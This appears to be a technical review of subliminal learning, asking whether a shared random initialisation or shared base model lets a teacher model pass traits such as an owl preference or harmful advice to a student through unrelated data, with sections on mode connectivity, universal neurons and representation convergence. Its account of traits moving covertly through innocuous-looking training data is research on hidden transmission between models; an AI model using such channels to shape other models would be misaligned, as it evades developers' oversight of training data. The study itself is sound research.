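# Whether a shared random initialisation makes models pass traits and representations to one another

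## What it means for two models to share a starting point

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training adjusts them. Training has to begin from some set of weights, and two networks can begin from the same set or from different ones. Researchers have asked how much this affects whether a network that learns from another's outputs picks up habits that those outputs do not visibly contain, and whether two networks that never exchange anything come to represent the world alike. The question became pressing after Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They trained a language model only on number sequences from a copy of it that they had told to love owls, and the model then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. This effect,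 which they call subliminal learning, mostly disappeared between unrelated models.

### Weights, seeds and other sources of chance

A network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, which are a long list of numbers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights need values before the first step. If all the units in a layer started out identical, they would all receive the same correction and stay identical, so programmers set most, but not all, of the weights to random numbers, which is called random initialisation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted 148 blocks of weights in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, of which 50 start at random and 98 start at fixed values that every run shares.

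A computer produces its random numbers by a deterministic procedure that starts from an integer, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. Two different seeds give initial weight vectors of about equal length that are nearly perpendicular, because almost any two random directions are in a space of so many dimensions. The distance between the vectors is therefore about $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of either. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) treats the architecture and training procedure as together defining a probability distribution over finished weights, with each seed yielding one draw from it.

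Training adds more randomness after the weights are initialised. Gradient descent works through the data in small batches and in random order, and image training often distorts each picture at random as well. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat all this as noise that changes a network's path even when its initial weights are fixed. For language models, shuffling can change the training sequences themselves as well as their order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new runs for each of five sizes of Pythia. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed produces sequences that no other run sees. The seed in those runs determines both the initial weights and the batches. Two models said only to "differ in seed" may therefore differ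 in their initial weights, their batches, or both.

Two training runs with the same seed and data order can still produce different models. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with both unchanged and got a different model from the original. They used eight processors, while the original developers had used 32. That changes the order in which the machines add up their partial results, and the resulting rounding differences can accumulate over a long run.

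### Base models, representations and outputs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens, or some 300 billion tokens in total. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The owl student, for example, saw 10,000 examples ten times each. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during training, and a base model is a checkpoint from which further training starts. Some authors reserve "base model" for a model that has not been trained as a chat assistant, but the wider use is common in the debate over subliminal learning. There, GPT-4.1 nano, a finished commercial chat model from OpenAI, counts as the base model of every model that researchers fine-tune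 from it.

When a network processes an input, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are its activations, and the vector of activations that a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The weights stay the same from input to input, while the representation changes. The last layer, the output head (in a language model, the unembedding matrix), turns the final vector into one score for each possible output. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

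$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of output $i$, and $T$ is a temperature, normally 1, which flattens the distribution when it is raised.

Two models can be similar in their weights, their representations or their outputs, and one kind of similarity doesn't guarantee the others. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights and exchanges two coordinates of the representation but leaves the outputs unchanged.

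### Distillation in its several forms

In distillation, one network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term for compressing a large model, or a group of models, into a small one. Its central observation was that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The teacher might rate one handwritten 2 as a thousand times more likely to be a 3 than a 7, with both probabilities at one in a million or less, and do the reverse for another 2. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both the teacher and the student so that such tiny differences would affect the student's loss.

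Training on the teacher's full probabilities is soft-label distillation. In hard-label distillation the student sees only which output the teacher produced. For language models this means ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote: at each position the student learns that the teacher chose one token, and nothing about the others. With soft labels it receives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, 50,304 numbers per position in Pythia-160M, and training reduces a measure of the gap between the two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

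$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ agree. It is not symmetric. With the teacher as $P$, the student has to put some probability wherever the teacher does. With the student as $P$, the penalty falls on the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the continuations it trains on, instead of the teacher. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, supplies its probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Some versions use only the teacher's probability for the token the student picked. Tang and colleagues use the whole distribution, which gives the student a great deal of information about the teacher even though it never trains on text the teacher wrote.

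What counts as "unrelated data" depends on whether the student trains on hard or soft labels. With hard labels, a researcher can check that a set of number sequences never mentions owls. With soft labels, checking the text is not enough, because the target at every position includes the teacher's probability for the word "owl", whatever the text is about. Soft labels also require two models that assign the same token numbers to the same pieces of text, whereas hard labels require only text, so fewer pairs of unrelated models can be compared using soft labels.

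### Four relations under one name

Two models can share a starting point by beginning training with the same random weights. Pythia-160M has three "data-seed" variants that started with its initial weights but were trained on the same text in different orders. By the end of pretraining, all four are different base models. Only networks of the same shape can share initial weights in this way. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ in depth and width, so no random seed could give them the same weights.

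Two models may share a starting point because they have the same base model. In the owl experiment, the teacher is GPT-4.1 nano with a standing instruction to love owls, and the student is GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on numbers the teacher generated. The instruction does not change the teacher's weights, so the student starts from the same weights that produced its training data.

Two models may share part of their training as well as their initial weights. Frankle and colleagues train an image classifier for $k$ steps, copy it, and train both copies to the end on different data orders. With $k = 0$, the copies share only their random initial weights. Fine-tuning two copies of a language model corresponds to setting $k$ to the full length of pretraining, except that the copies then usually train on new data rather than more of the pretraining data.

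Finally, two models may have different weights but matched initial behaviour. In an experiment with small classifiers of handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues gave the student its own random weights and then, before distillation, trained it to reproduce some of the untrained teacher's outputs. They call this step behavioural cloning. Afterwards $\theta_S \neq \theta_T$, but $f_{\theta_S}(x) \approx f_{\theta_T}(x)$ for the outputs and the kind of inputs used in the matching, though not necessarily for others.

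Models with the same base model share a stretch of training, and models that share a stretch of training began from the same random weights. The reverse does not hold, as the data-seed variants show. Matched behaviour is separate from these relations between weights, since it requires only similar outputs.

### What "same initialisation" usually means

Researchers have long used "initialised" for both random and trained weights. Hinton and colleagues used it both ways in one paper. They randomly initialised ten speech models with different values, and they planned specialist image models, each "initialized with the weights of the generalist model", which had already trained for months.

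In work on subliminal learning, a shared starting point nearly always means a shared trained checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues describe students "initialized as GPT-4.1". They also treat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as sharing an initialisation, based on a podcast interview with an OpenAI developer. Their earlier summary of this work, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), says that this pair was probably "trained from the same checkpoint" and gives the general condition for the effect as "the same base model". Later papers word this condition differently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives it as a shared base model, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) says that teacher and student "must share the same weight initialization".

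It is reasonable to call a pretrained checkpoint the "initialisation", because a fine-tuning run starts from it. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about single steps of gradient descent, which requires only that teacher and student have equal weights when the step begins, whether those weights are random or the product of months of training. But a reader who takes "initialisation" to mean the random numbers will attribute to the random seed effects that may come from pretraining.

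Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano share their initial random weights, architecture, vocabulary, training text, the order of that text, and the rounding errors made during training. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were built separately and have no known training run in common. Comparing same-base pairs with different-base pairs therefore changes many things at once, and can't by itself show what the random seed contributes. That requires varying one factor at a time, which Tang and colleagues set out to do with Pythia models that have the same random weights but a different data order, the same data order but different random weights, or neither in common.

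Such designs depend on the models being labelled correctly. The released Pythia models that were supposed to isolate the effect of the random initial weights differ from the original model at step 0. But Tang and colleagues found that at step 1 every randomly initialised block matches the original's exactly, apparently because something had reset the weights. The finished models were trained from the step 1 weights, so the researchers had to train replacements.

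### Two questions and three claims

A trait is a measurable tendency, such as naming owls or giving harmful advice. To test whether training passes a trait from teacher to student, an experimenter compares the student with a control student trained by a teacher without the trait. Testing whether two models have similar representations doesn't require training one on the other. The experimenter feeds both finished models the same inputs and compares the vectors they compute. Individual coordinates need not correspond, so the experimenter usually checks whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The platonic representation hypothesis is a claim about such similarity. It holds that increasingly capable models converge on one representation of the world, whatever their starting point.

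van der Wal and colleagues assess agreement in behaviour separately from representations. They measure agreement by how often models from different seeds give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, corrected for chance, and examine representations by training small classifiers to read linguistic information out of them. Similarity in representations does not determine whether traits pass between models. Two models could represent inputs similarly but have such different weights that a training signal which shifts one towards liking owls does not shift the other towards anything in particular. A trait could also pass through some regularity in the data that any student would pick up, even if the two networks were not especially alike.

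"Traits pass because the models share a start" can mean three things. The first is that a shared start is necessary, so no transfer happens without one. A single well-controlled case of transfer between models with different starts would refute this. Failures to find such transfer support it only weakly, because the effect may have been too small to detect or the training settings wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore ask, for each kind of difference between models, whether transfer exists for some combination of teacher and student, however weak it is on average. The second is that a shared start is sufficient, so transfer always follows from it. One pair with a shared start and no transfer would refute this. The third is that a shared start strengthens transfer, so the effect is larger with it than without it, other things being equal. This can be true even if the other two claims are false,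 and only a comparison of effect sizes can test it.

Cloud and colleagues prove that equal starting weights are sufficient for one small enough step of imitation to improve the student on the teacher's own training objective, unless the two updates are exactly perpendicular. They note that the theorem "requires" a shared initialisation, but this means that the proof assumes one. The conclusion might still hold in some cases without that assumption, so the theorem does not show that a shared initialisation is necessary.

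Each claim also needs to specify what the models share, because models with a common base model also share random initial weights, but the reverse need not hold. Pythia-160M and any one of its data-seed variants share random weights but not a base model. Transfer between those two models would refute the claim that a common base model is necessary, but would leave open whether common random weights are. Transfer between models with different random weights would refute both necessity claims. If common random weights were enough for transfer, a common base model would be enough too. However, successes with a common base model, however many, would not show that common random weights are enough.

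## Where training ends when it starts from the same or from different weights

A shared initialisation can affect what passes from teacher to student only if the trained weights still depend on it. Testing for this dependence means comparing trained networks weight by weight, which is difficult because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

### Relabelling the hidden units

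Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, the network computes the absolute value:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$$

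With incoming weights of 1 and −1, the two units output 3 and 0 for an input of 3, and the network adds these to get 3. Swapping the units along with their connections changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and the unit outputs to 0 and 3, so the total is still 3. The two networks give the same output for every other input too. But their weight lists, $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$, average to $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and a network with those averaged weights outputs 0 for every input.

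The same holds for a hidden layer of any size. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write a layer's incoming weights as $W_1$, its biases as $b_1$ and its outgoing weights as $W_2$. For any permutation matrix $P$, which reorders a list without changing its entries, the replacement

$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^\top$$

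leaves the function unchanged. The layer treats each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after that step makes no difference, and $P^\top$ then undoes the reordering. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, which is more than $10^{1166}$. Two networks that start from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same one. Two networks that start from the same weights begin with the same ordering, but they may not keep it.

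### Straight lines between trained networks

Averaging is also how researchers test whether two real networks have compatible weights. They move in a straight line from one set of weights, $\theta_A$, to the other, $\theta_B$, and measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$ along the way. The loss barrier is the largest excess over what the two ends would lead one to expect:

$$\mathcal{B}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sup_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \big(\lambda \mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

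If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The two versions of the absolute-value network don't meet this condition. On the line between them the output is $|2\lambda - 1|\,|x|$, which is zero at the midpoint. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

A loss basin is a region of weight space in which the loss stays low along the straight line between any two networks. The definition requires a straight line because earlier work found that curved paths of low loss connect practically any two trained networks. If curves counted, practically all trained networks would share one basin.

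Frankle and colleagues used this test on their pairs of copies, which finish training on different data orders. They counted a pair as connected if the barrier in error rate was below 2 percentage points. When the copies shared only their random initial weights, LeNet, a 266,000-weight classifier of handwritten digits, was the only network to pass. For all the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

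Copies did end in one basin if they shared a short stretch of training before they split. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps, or about 3%. VGG-16 needed 1.5%. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, needed 16% and 20%. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for the full number of steps after the split, and the results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

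In these larger networks, the random initial weights alone do not determine which basin a network ends in, because that is settled early in training. Small digit classifiers are the exception, and Cloud and colleagues used them for their experiments with shared random weights. In networks that small, a shared seed may be enough to lead two models to the same basin, which takes a shared checkpoint in larger networks.

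### Fine-tuned copies of one base model

The copies in a subliminal learning experiment share far more than 20% of their training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied a closer analogue. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it more than once on the same new data, either chest X-rays or one of several sets of photographs, clip art and sketches. They also trained networks on those datasets from random weights. The fine-tuned models had no barrier between them, and averaging two of them sometimes gave a model slightly better than either. There were clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both runs started with the same random weights.

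The fine-tuned models were also close together in weight space. On clip art, two of them were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on X-rays (200 against 255). Two fine-tuned models shared more mistakes than two trained from scratch, and their representations were far more alike. In an early block of layers, CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for two models fine-tuned on X-rays and 0.009 for two trained from scratch.

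A barrier between two networks does not prove that their units are in different orders. On the X-ray data, Neyshabur and colleagues found a small barrier even between the best and final checkpoints of a single run from scratch. Because both checkpoints lie on the same training path, a wholesale reshuffling of units between them seems unlikely. Two networks can keep their units in the same order and still move far enough apart that their average performs badly. The absence of a barrier is easier to interpret, because networks with units in different orders would be very unlikely to average well.

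Language models fine-tuned from the same base do not always end up in the same basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports tests on models fine-tuned for three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a sentence is grammatical. Models fine-tuned from the same base ended up in a small set of basins, and those in the same basin tended to generalise in the same way to unfamiliar data. The researchers also looked for a relabelling of units that would merge the basins, but found none better than leaving every unit where it was. So these models apparently kept common labels and still learned different strategies.

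### How much of the barrier a relabelling removes

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation symmetry explains the barriers between independently trained networks. If so, putting one network's units in the right order would place both networks in the same basin. Theus and colleagues note that a formal proof has been hard to find, so support for the conjecture comes mostly from experiments.

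*Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, contains the best-known experiments and compares three ways of finding the right order. Activation matching pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs. Weight matching needs no data and reorders units to make the two sets of weights as similar as possible. An exact search is infeasible, so the algorithm repeatedly reorders one layer at a time while holding its neighbours fixed. The third method starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts the order by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network. Reordering removed the whole barrier for ResNets with a modified normalisation step, and later work extended the result to ResNets with standard normalisation.

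Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries beyond the order of their units. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. Between layers, the only nonlinear operation on this vector is a normalisation step, which (once some of its parameters have been moved into neighbouring layers) only rescales the vector's length. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from it, and the function stays the same. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, has still more freedom. Its scores depend on two weight matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, and for any invertible matrix $A$,

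$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-\top})^\top = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

Theus and colleagues built these symmetries into the search. They trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of tiny photographs, and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. Each model in a group used a different random seed.

| Alignment before averaging | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, GPT-2 type |
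|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching with permutations alone removed between 64% and 78% of the barrier. Adding rotations removed the rest for the image models and raised the reduction for the language models to about 91%. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst averaged model gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models give it, and a barrier of 0.41 means about two-thirds of that probability.

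The learned method has an advantage because it tunes the alignment on the same loss that the barrier measures. This does not undermine the result for the image models, because the transformations do not change the function each model computes. But the models are very small, and each pair has the same architecture and training data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights and often appears once the comparison accounts for symmetries.

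Theus and colleagues examined the rotation that weight matching found between the residual streams of independently trained models. Its angles were spread about evenly around the circle, so it looked like an arbitrary rotation. Networks with different starts may therefore reach much the same solution but represent it in different coordinates, and in transformers these coordinates differ in much more than the order of the units.

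### Which features recur across seeds

If two independently trained networks were the same up to a reordering of their units, each unit in one should have a counterpart in the other. In an early study of this question, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) called the idea that separate networks arrive at the same features "convergent learning". They found that networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces, meaning the same small sets of directions taken together, but that the individual units divided those subspaces up differently.

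Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for counterparts in language models. They used five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random initialisations and recorded how strongly every neuron (a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer) responded to each of 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in model $a$, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models. High correlations can also arise by chance when there are so many candidates, so they repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons at random within each layer. The difference, averaged over the set $M$ of other models, is the neuron's excess correlation:

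$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} \Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.27%) met this threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

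Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, so the exact share means little. The criterion is also an average, so a neuron could pass it without a good match in every model. But for universal neurons, the best and worst of the four correlations differed by only about 0.1 on average. Many of these neurons have an obvious function, such as responding to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. Their counterparts in the other models tend to be at a similar depth.

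*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training and looks for universal neurons, which are neurons whose activations correlate strongly across separately trained models. They appear early and become steadily more common, and over 80% of them are still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them raises the loss significantly, so they matter more than their number suggests.

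Re-basin methods can succeed despite this small share because two networks can average well if most units have a roughly compatible partner, whereas Gurnee and colleagues require a strong correlation with a single neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and two networks can combine the same underlying features into neurons differently.

### The seed of the model and the seed of the tool

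For this reason many researchers look for features in combinations of neurons. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction corresponds to one concept. But the autoencoder also starts from random weights, so there are two seeds to keep apart, the language model's and the autoencoder's.

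Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the activations of the same language model over the same data, varying only the autoencoder's seed. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that limit activity through a penalty in the loss were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

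Each of these comparisons used only one model, so they are not evidence about models with different starting weights, but they show how such evidence could be misread. Someone who trained one autoencoder on each of two language models and found 30% of the features in common could not attribute the other 70% to differences between the models, because the same mismatch can appear when the models are identical. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are one useful way of dividing up the activations and should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

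The features that vary between autoencoders seem to be the less important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied subspaces that recurred from one autoencoder to the next. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found the same pattern of shared subspaces with different directions inside them when comparing image networks with different starting weights.

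### Whether a trained language model still carries its seed

Symmetry makes two networks with different initial weights hard to compare, but it does not show whether either network keeps any trace of those weights. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) report in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that language models trained on identical data can be told apart by the text they write, and that a different random seed alone can be enough. But the seed may also have changed the data order, so this does not isolate the effect of the initial weights.

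Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, did isolate them. Their method relies on the fact that untrained transformers predict some tokens far more often than others, even when the input is random. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights on sequences of 1,024 random tokens. With one seed, the same token was the top prediction for 6.35% of the sequences, and with another seed a different token was the top prediction for 10.2%. An even spread over the vocabulary would give each token about 0.002%. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-type model, where the most favoured token never exceeded 0.1%.

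The cause is that the network pushes all inputs towards one direction, which its random weights determine. The activation function in each feed-forward layer lets positive values through and suppresses negative ones, so its outputs have something in common whatever the input. In a simplified version of such a layer, Li and colleagues found that the outputs for unrelated inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.31, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Untrained attention does little more than average the vectors at different positions, which preserves the common part and cancels much of the rest. If vectors of equal length have a pairwise similarity of $\rho$, the averages of two separate groups of $T$ vectors have a similarity of

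$$\frac{\rho T}{1 + (T-1)\rho} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1} \quad \text{for } \rho = \tfrac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

For 128 tokens this comes to 0.98, which matches their measurement. The final vector then points in almost the same direction for every input, and the tokens whose output weights happen to point that way get the highest scores.

Training overwrites nearly all of this. Tong and colleagues fed the same 10,000 random sequences to a network before and after training and correlated the rankings of its outputs across the sequences. The correlation was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance and levelled off rather than falling to zero. To test whether one model descends from another, they selected the outputs that scored lowest on average in both models, computed the rank correlation for each, and checked whether the correlations as a group were higher than those between two tables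 of random numbers.

Four 12-layer networks were trained from different random weights on the same roughly 10 billion tokens, in the same order. The test matched each trained network to its own starting weights (p < 0.01) and to none of the others', although one comparison came fairly close (p = 0.035). The match also survived further training on children's stories or computer code. The test identified CodeLlama as a descendant of Llama 2 after 500 billion further tokens, but CodeLlama started from Llama 2's trained weights, so this result does not show how long a trace of the random starting weights lasts.

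The final version of *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang et al., 2026) describes the biases as "weak in magnitude". The test can detect a correlation of 0.006 because it pools thousands of inputs, which are noise that no user would type. A correlation this small is enough to identify a model's origin, but it gives no reason to think that the seed noticeably affects how the model handles ordinary text or what it would learn from a teacher.

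### Moving a weight change between networks

Common coordinates matter because the effect of a weight change depends on the network it is applied to. Adding 1 to the first incoming weight in the first version of the absolute-value network doubles the output for positive inputs, but in the swapped version it changes that weight from −1 to 0, which removes the response to negative inputs.

*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that weight changes learned in one network can be useful in another with different starting weights, provided they are first permuted to suit it. The researchers applied the permuted sequence of changes from one training run to a second network, which then did better than chance without any training of its own and learned faster afterwards. In tests where both starting points were pretrained models, the transferred network, after a little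 fine-tuning, landed in nearly the same loss basin as one fine-tuned from the second model in the ordinary way.

Two models fine-tuned from one base start with identical coordinates, and experiments on image classifiers suggest that they largely keep them, so there is no need to translate between the two. Models that share only their random weights also start this way, but outside the smallest networks they do not reliably end in the same basin. In distillation, however, the student has to learn its own weight changes through training. Applying the weight change that made one copy of a base model favour owls to another copy would have the same effect, but that does not show that training the second copy on number sequences would produce that change.

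## The platonic representation hypothesis and the evidence for and against it

Two transformers trained from different seeds can reach much the same solution in coordinates that differ by an arbitrary rotation. Researchers can still compare what the networks have learned by checking which inputs each one represents as similar, because a rotation doesn't change those similarities. The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that the similarities will agree more and more as networks improve, whatever their initial weights.

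In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper that also reports results, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, an image and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data should recover the structure of the events behind them.

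Huh and colleagues describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, the table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so coordinates play no part in the comparison.

The hypothesis claims that networks become more alike as they become more capable, and that what they come to share is a model of the world, not just a by-product of similar training. Similarity scores test the first claim directly but provide little evidence about the second. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the inference to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a more modest reading, that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations, and warns that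 part of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues first argue that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, because each task a network has to perform rules some out. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a great many tasks at once, so relatively few representations should be adequate for language models.

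They also argue that network size matters. If there is one best representation, a small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. But it can also fit the same data in more ways, including needlessly complicated ones, which could make networks' representations diverge. Huh and colleagues therefore add that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias grows with size. Part of the bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and part from the training process itself.

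Starting weights do not appear anywhere in this argument. They would lose their influence because training leaves fewer and fewer solutions for them to select between. However, tasks do not determine a representation even when they determine every output, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out. Suppose the last layer multiplies the representation $h(x)$ by a matrix $W$. Then for any invertible matrix $V$,

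$$W h(x) = (W V^{-1})\,(V h(x)).$$

A network with the representation $Vh$ gives exactly the same outputs as one with $h$, but $V$ may stretch some directions and squeeze others, which changes the distances between the representations of inputs. Training on more tasks therefore cannot determine which of the two a network learns. Networks will agree on distances only if something like the preference for simple solutions favours one of them.

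To say what the networks converge on, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world of separate events, each of which a camera or a writer records without loss. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

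where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If two events coincide four times as often as they would if they were unrelated, their inner product is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ above the constant. Lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text arrive at the same kernel.

Real recordings lose information. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect the information shared by two kinds of input to limit how closely their representations can agree. Consistent with this, they found that language and vision models agreed more when captions were more detailed. They also restrict the argument to systems trained for many purposes, because a specialised system may do better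 with shortcuts.

### The comparison of vision and language models

The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used captioned images from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then checked whether the two models represented the same items as similar. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also scored better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

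The highest agreement between vision and language models was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours compared for each item. For one pair of layers and 1,024 captioned images, random matching would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

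The CLIP vision models were trained on images paired with text, and their representations were more similar to those of the language models than the other vision models' were. The similarity fell after further training on ImageNet classification. This fits the argument that training on many tasks constrains a representation more than training on a single narrow one.

### Four measures of similarity

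Later disputes are largely about measurement. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors that two models compute for the same $n$ inputs, with one input per row and the average row subtracted from each row.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure behind the 0.16, counts how many of each input's $k$ closest inputs are the same in both models:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

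Here $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the first model. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, what order they rank in, or how the other inputs are arranged.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inner products of all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

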